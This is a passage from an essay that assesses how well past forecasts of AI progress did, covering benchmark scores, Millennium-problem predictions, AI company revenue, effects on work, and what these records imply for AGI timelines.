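Here τ is how many years ahead the forecast looks and m is the number of past yearly changes it is based on. If m is 5, the expression equals 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead, 10 for five years and 100 for 20 years. The typical error is the square root of the expression, so it is about three times as large at five years as at one, and nine times as large at 20. Farmer and Lafond made more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies, and the errors grew at about this rate. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted.

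Technologies that improved faster were also harder to predict. For one improving as fast as AI's time horizon did from 2019 to 2025, the pattern in their data implies a typical yearly shock of about 0.78 years' worth of progress. With six years of data, a forecast four years ahead would then typically be off by

0.78 × √(4 + 4²/6) ≈ 2 years' worth of progress

At the original pace of one doubling every seven months, that is a factor of about 11 in the time horizon. This is only a rough guide, since a time horizon is not a cost, but it suggests how wide the error margins on such a forecast should be even if the trend holds.

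Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no clear improvement over their whole record, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster in the early years could not have known which technologies to drop, so the results are better evidence that technologies that have improved steadily will continue to do so than that a promising technology will improve steadily. Relying on experts is not a safe alternative, since American forecasts of the cost of nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

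Both teams also needed a unit that stayed the same over time, such as a kilowatt-hour. A television set is a poor unit because televisions have improved so much. Progress in AI is harder to measure than either. Percentage scores have a ceiling, METR has twice replaced the tasks behind its time horizons, and nobody has a unit for novelty. A cost series also tracks something that people can already make. Farmer and Lafond could estimate a roughly 5% chance that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013, but they could not have used their data to predict when somebody would invent a new kind of solar cell.

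### Benchmark scores

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament, mostly about threats to humanity, for 169 superforecasters and specialists. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the first 38 questions with known answers, including four about AI benchmarks. The table shows the probabilities participants gave to the actual outcomes.

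| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

How badly the superforecasters did depends on how closely the four results are connected. If the results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. If they had a common cause, such as a general improvement in language models, the implied chance could be as high as 2.3%. The second figure is probably closer to the truth, which makes the tournament look more like one large surprise than four separate ones.

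Across all 38 questions, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events or quantities that change slowly, which suit such rules.

Epoch AI scored a survey in which 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals, predicted results for the end of 2025. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, made predictions in August 2025 for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of 339 experts (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). He later reviewed these and many other people's predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The last row of the table comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

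| Forecaster | Target | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey median | RE-Bench (machine learning research), end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Survey median | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Survey median | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Survey median | OSWorld (simple computer tasks), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| Survey median | Cybench (cybersecurity contests), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
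| Todd | FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests), end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| LEAP experts, median | METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

The survey's respondents were about right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, but they underestimated progress on OSWorld and Cybench and overestimated it on SWE-bench Verified. From the reasons they gave, Epoch AI suspects that many underestimated progress on Cybench because they didn't extend the existing trend and because they thought companies would be reluctant to publicise high hacking scores.

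The panel expected much slower progress than occurred. Todd was more optimistic than most of its members, yet he expected lower scores on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 than the survey's median respondent had expected a year earlier. He also predicted 97% for 2030, a level that models had almost reached by September 2026. He blames two mistakes. After progress sped up in 2024, he often set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress continued at the faster rate. He also failed to appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

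Both explanations are reasons to prefer extrapolation to judgement, at least for benchmarks and over a year or two. Extending the recent trend on a suitable scale would have worked better than assuming progress would return to its earlier pace. But forecasters still had to pick the right trend, and in early 2025 they had little data for telling a lasting acceleration from a brief one.

### First solutions to unsolved problems

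Forecasters were furthest off about problems that nobody had solved. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. LEAP's experts were more optimistic in 2025, when the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040, according to Murphy and colleagues. Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium problems, in September 2026.

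A 7% event should happen about one time in 14, so this miss alone does not show that Todd's estimate was unreasonable. Todd explained that he had thought there might be a larger gap between difficult problems with known answers, such as FrontierMath's, and new insights. That is close to the sceptics' view of novel tasks, and in mathematics it led to a poor forecast. The result is good evidence that progress on benchmarks carried over to unsolved mathematical problems faster than most informed people expected.

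Simple trend extrapolation would also have failed to predict the breakthroughs of 2026. AI had solved no Millennium problems in any year up to 2025, so extending that trend would have predicted none the next year. The argument from flat ARC-AGI-2 scores went wrong in a similar way. To predict the breakthroughs, a forecaster had to infer from rising scores on solved problems that AI would succeed on unsolved ones, which meant extrapolating to more novel problems as well as to a later date. Few people made that inference with any confidence. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one who did, in July 2025, and notes that Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

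Other optimists were wrong. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* grades a collection of public statements, including these:

- One forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium problem in 2025.
- Another expected AGI by the end of 2025, defined as a program that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could.
- A third predicted 75% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025, when the best score was 37.2%.

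All three forecasts missed their deadlines, but the first and third came true, or very nearly did, within another year. Similarly, Todd found that developments AI company leaders expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

### Revenue, work and public opinion

Forecasters underestimated AI revenue, even though money has a clear unit. The respondents in Epoch AI's review expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's out-of-date baseline of $4.7 billion, when the actual figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Revenue then grew almost fivefold in a year, while many respondents had assumed it would double or triple, so even with the right baseline their forecasts would have reached only about $19 billion.

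Superforecasters then predicted $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies reached $100 billion in July. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion, which covered leading AI companies generally, may prove too high.

Forecasts about ordinary working life were closer. Most LEAP forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the result was 5.7%. Most also expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd judges that they were right. People who expected AI to transform work almost immediately did badly. Taylor's list includes two such predictions that she judges false. One was that one AI agent would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. The other, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor calls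 this one false "in the relevant sense" because she does not think the number of lines is what matters.

Survey respondents also overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6% did. But they underestimated revenue and were roughly right about several benchmarks, so they had no single bias that a forecaster could correct for.

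### Whether to correct for caution

This record also gives some reason to expect more AI progress than forecasters predict, because they have been too cautious in the past. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers whose estimate gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than the estimate from a survey the year before. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord reproduces a chart in which the average Metaculus forecast fell from about 50 years until AGI to about five, within a five-year period.

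A good forecaster's revisions should not be predictable. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance today, and is sure they will give it 40% next year, should give it 40% now. A long run of revisions in one direction is therefore a sign that forecasters reacted too slowly. But it could also come from one or two surprises, such as ChatGPT and the reasoning models, that changed everybody's forecasts at once.

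The scored forecasts on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, the time horizon and the Millennium problems all depended on the same reasoning models and the same methods of training on checkable answers. Someone who underestimated those methods would have been too low on all four. That is one mistake, and it doesn't show that the forecaster's next one will be in the same direction. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters and experts who underestimated AI overestimated green technology. The superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the real amount was 0.01 million.

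The size of any correction also depends heavily on whose errors we use to estimate it. Todd forecast 32% for FrontierMath (odds of about 0.47), so his odds needed multiplying by 33 to match a score of 94% (odds of 15.7). Applying that factor to the survey's forecast of 40% for the end of 2025 would have given 96%, but the actual score was 40.7%.

Some forecasters who expected very fast progress overestimated its pace. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their own scenario with events and found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace they had described, a figure they later revised to about 75%. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, but scores on SWE-bench Verified were well behind.

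A scenario like *AI 2027* tends to move too quickly even if every step is reasonable. Suppose a story has five steps, and each has a 60% chance of taking four months and a 40% chance of taking 12. If the author gives every step its most likely length, the story takes 20 months, but the average total is 36 months, and the chance that all five steps take four months is about 8%. The pace of *AI 2027* was faster than its authors' median forecasts, so grading the scenario is not quite the same as grading their forecasts.

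Finally, many forecasters have already adjusted their forecasts. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, LEAP's experts and superforecasters raised their estimates of how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Todd writes that he had corrected his two mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. Correcting a forecast for caution when the forecaster has already done so would count the same evidence twice. But some adjustments have been too small. When the record 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, LEAP's experts predicted that it would be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. METR measured a time horizon of 3.1 hours before the survey had closed.

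It therefore seems reasonable to modestly correct forecasts for measurable tasks over the next year or so, mainly those that have favoured a slower trend than the recent one. A similar correction to AGI forecasts would need separate support.

### From one-year forecasts to AGI

Epoch AI's review suggests that forecasters' short-term records on benchmarks give little help in choosing between their dates for AGI. Epoch AI asked respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Those who expected this by 2030 were about as accurate in their predictions for 2025 as those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

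People who agree about benchmark progress can still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because they disagree about what benchmarks measure. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. Erdil's longer timelines may not depend on slower benchmark progress, so a year of fast progress won't necessarily count against him. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the first questions and their views about long-run risks, the tournament's main subject.

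Another difficulty is how far ahead AI forecasts look. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were as reliable as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. Both periods are shorter than a year. LEAP's experts gave an 80% chance that most of their panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and their median date was 2050 if it happens at all. Nobody has a scored record of AI forecasts over a period close to that long.

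Failed predictions of AGI are also weaker evidence about when it will arrive than they seem. Until AGI arrives, every prediction whose date has passed will have failed, whether AGI is one year away or fifty. Forecasts for 2050 cannot have failed yet, so counting failures unfairly favors them. The failures rule out dates that have already passed, and they are a good reason to distrust people who were very confident of an early date, but they do little to help anyone choose between 2030 and 2060.

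It may not be clear when a forecast has come true. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can see it from below, but once they are in the mist they cannot agree on when they entered it. He notes that an article in *Nature* has already argued that current systems count as AGI, though he would set the bar higher. He concludes that everyone should spread their probabilities over a wide range of dates, because well-informed people still disagree so much about when AI will transform the world. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the best-known advocates of short timelines, already does this. In the forecast Ord reproduces, Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2030, but his 80% interval runs from 2027 to beyond 2050.

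Disagreement among experts is a good reason to avoid both very high estimates and very low ones, such as Benson-Tilsen's of about 1% by 2030. It doesn't determine where the middle of the range should be. The 2022 tournament's question about AGI depends on whether one person, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, affirms by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and domain experts gave it 9%.
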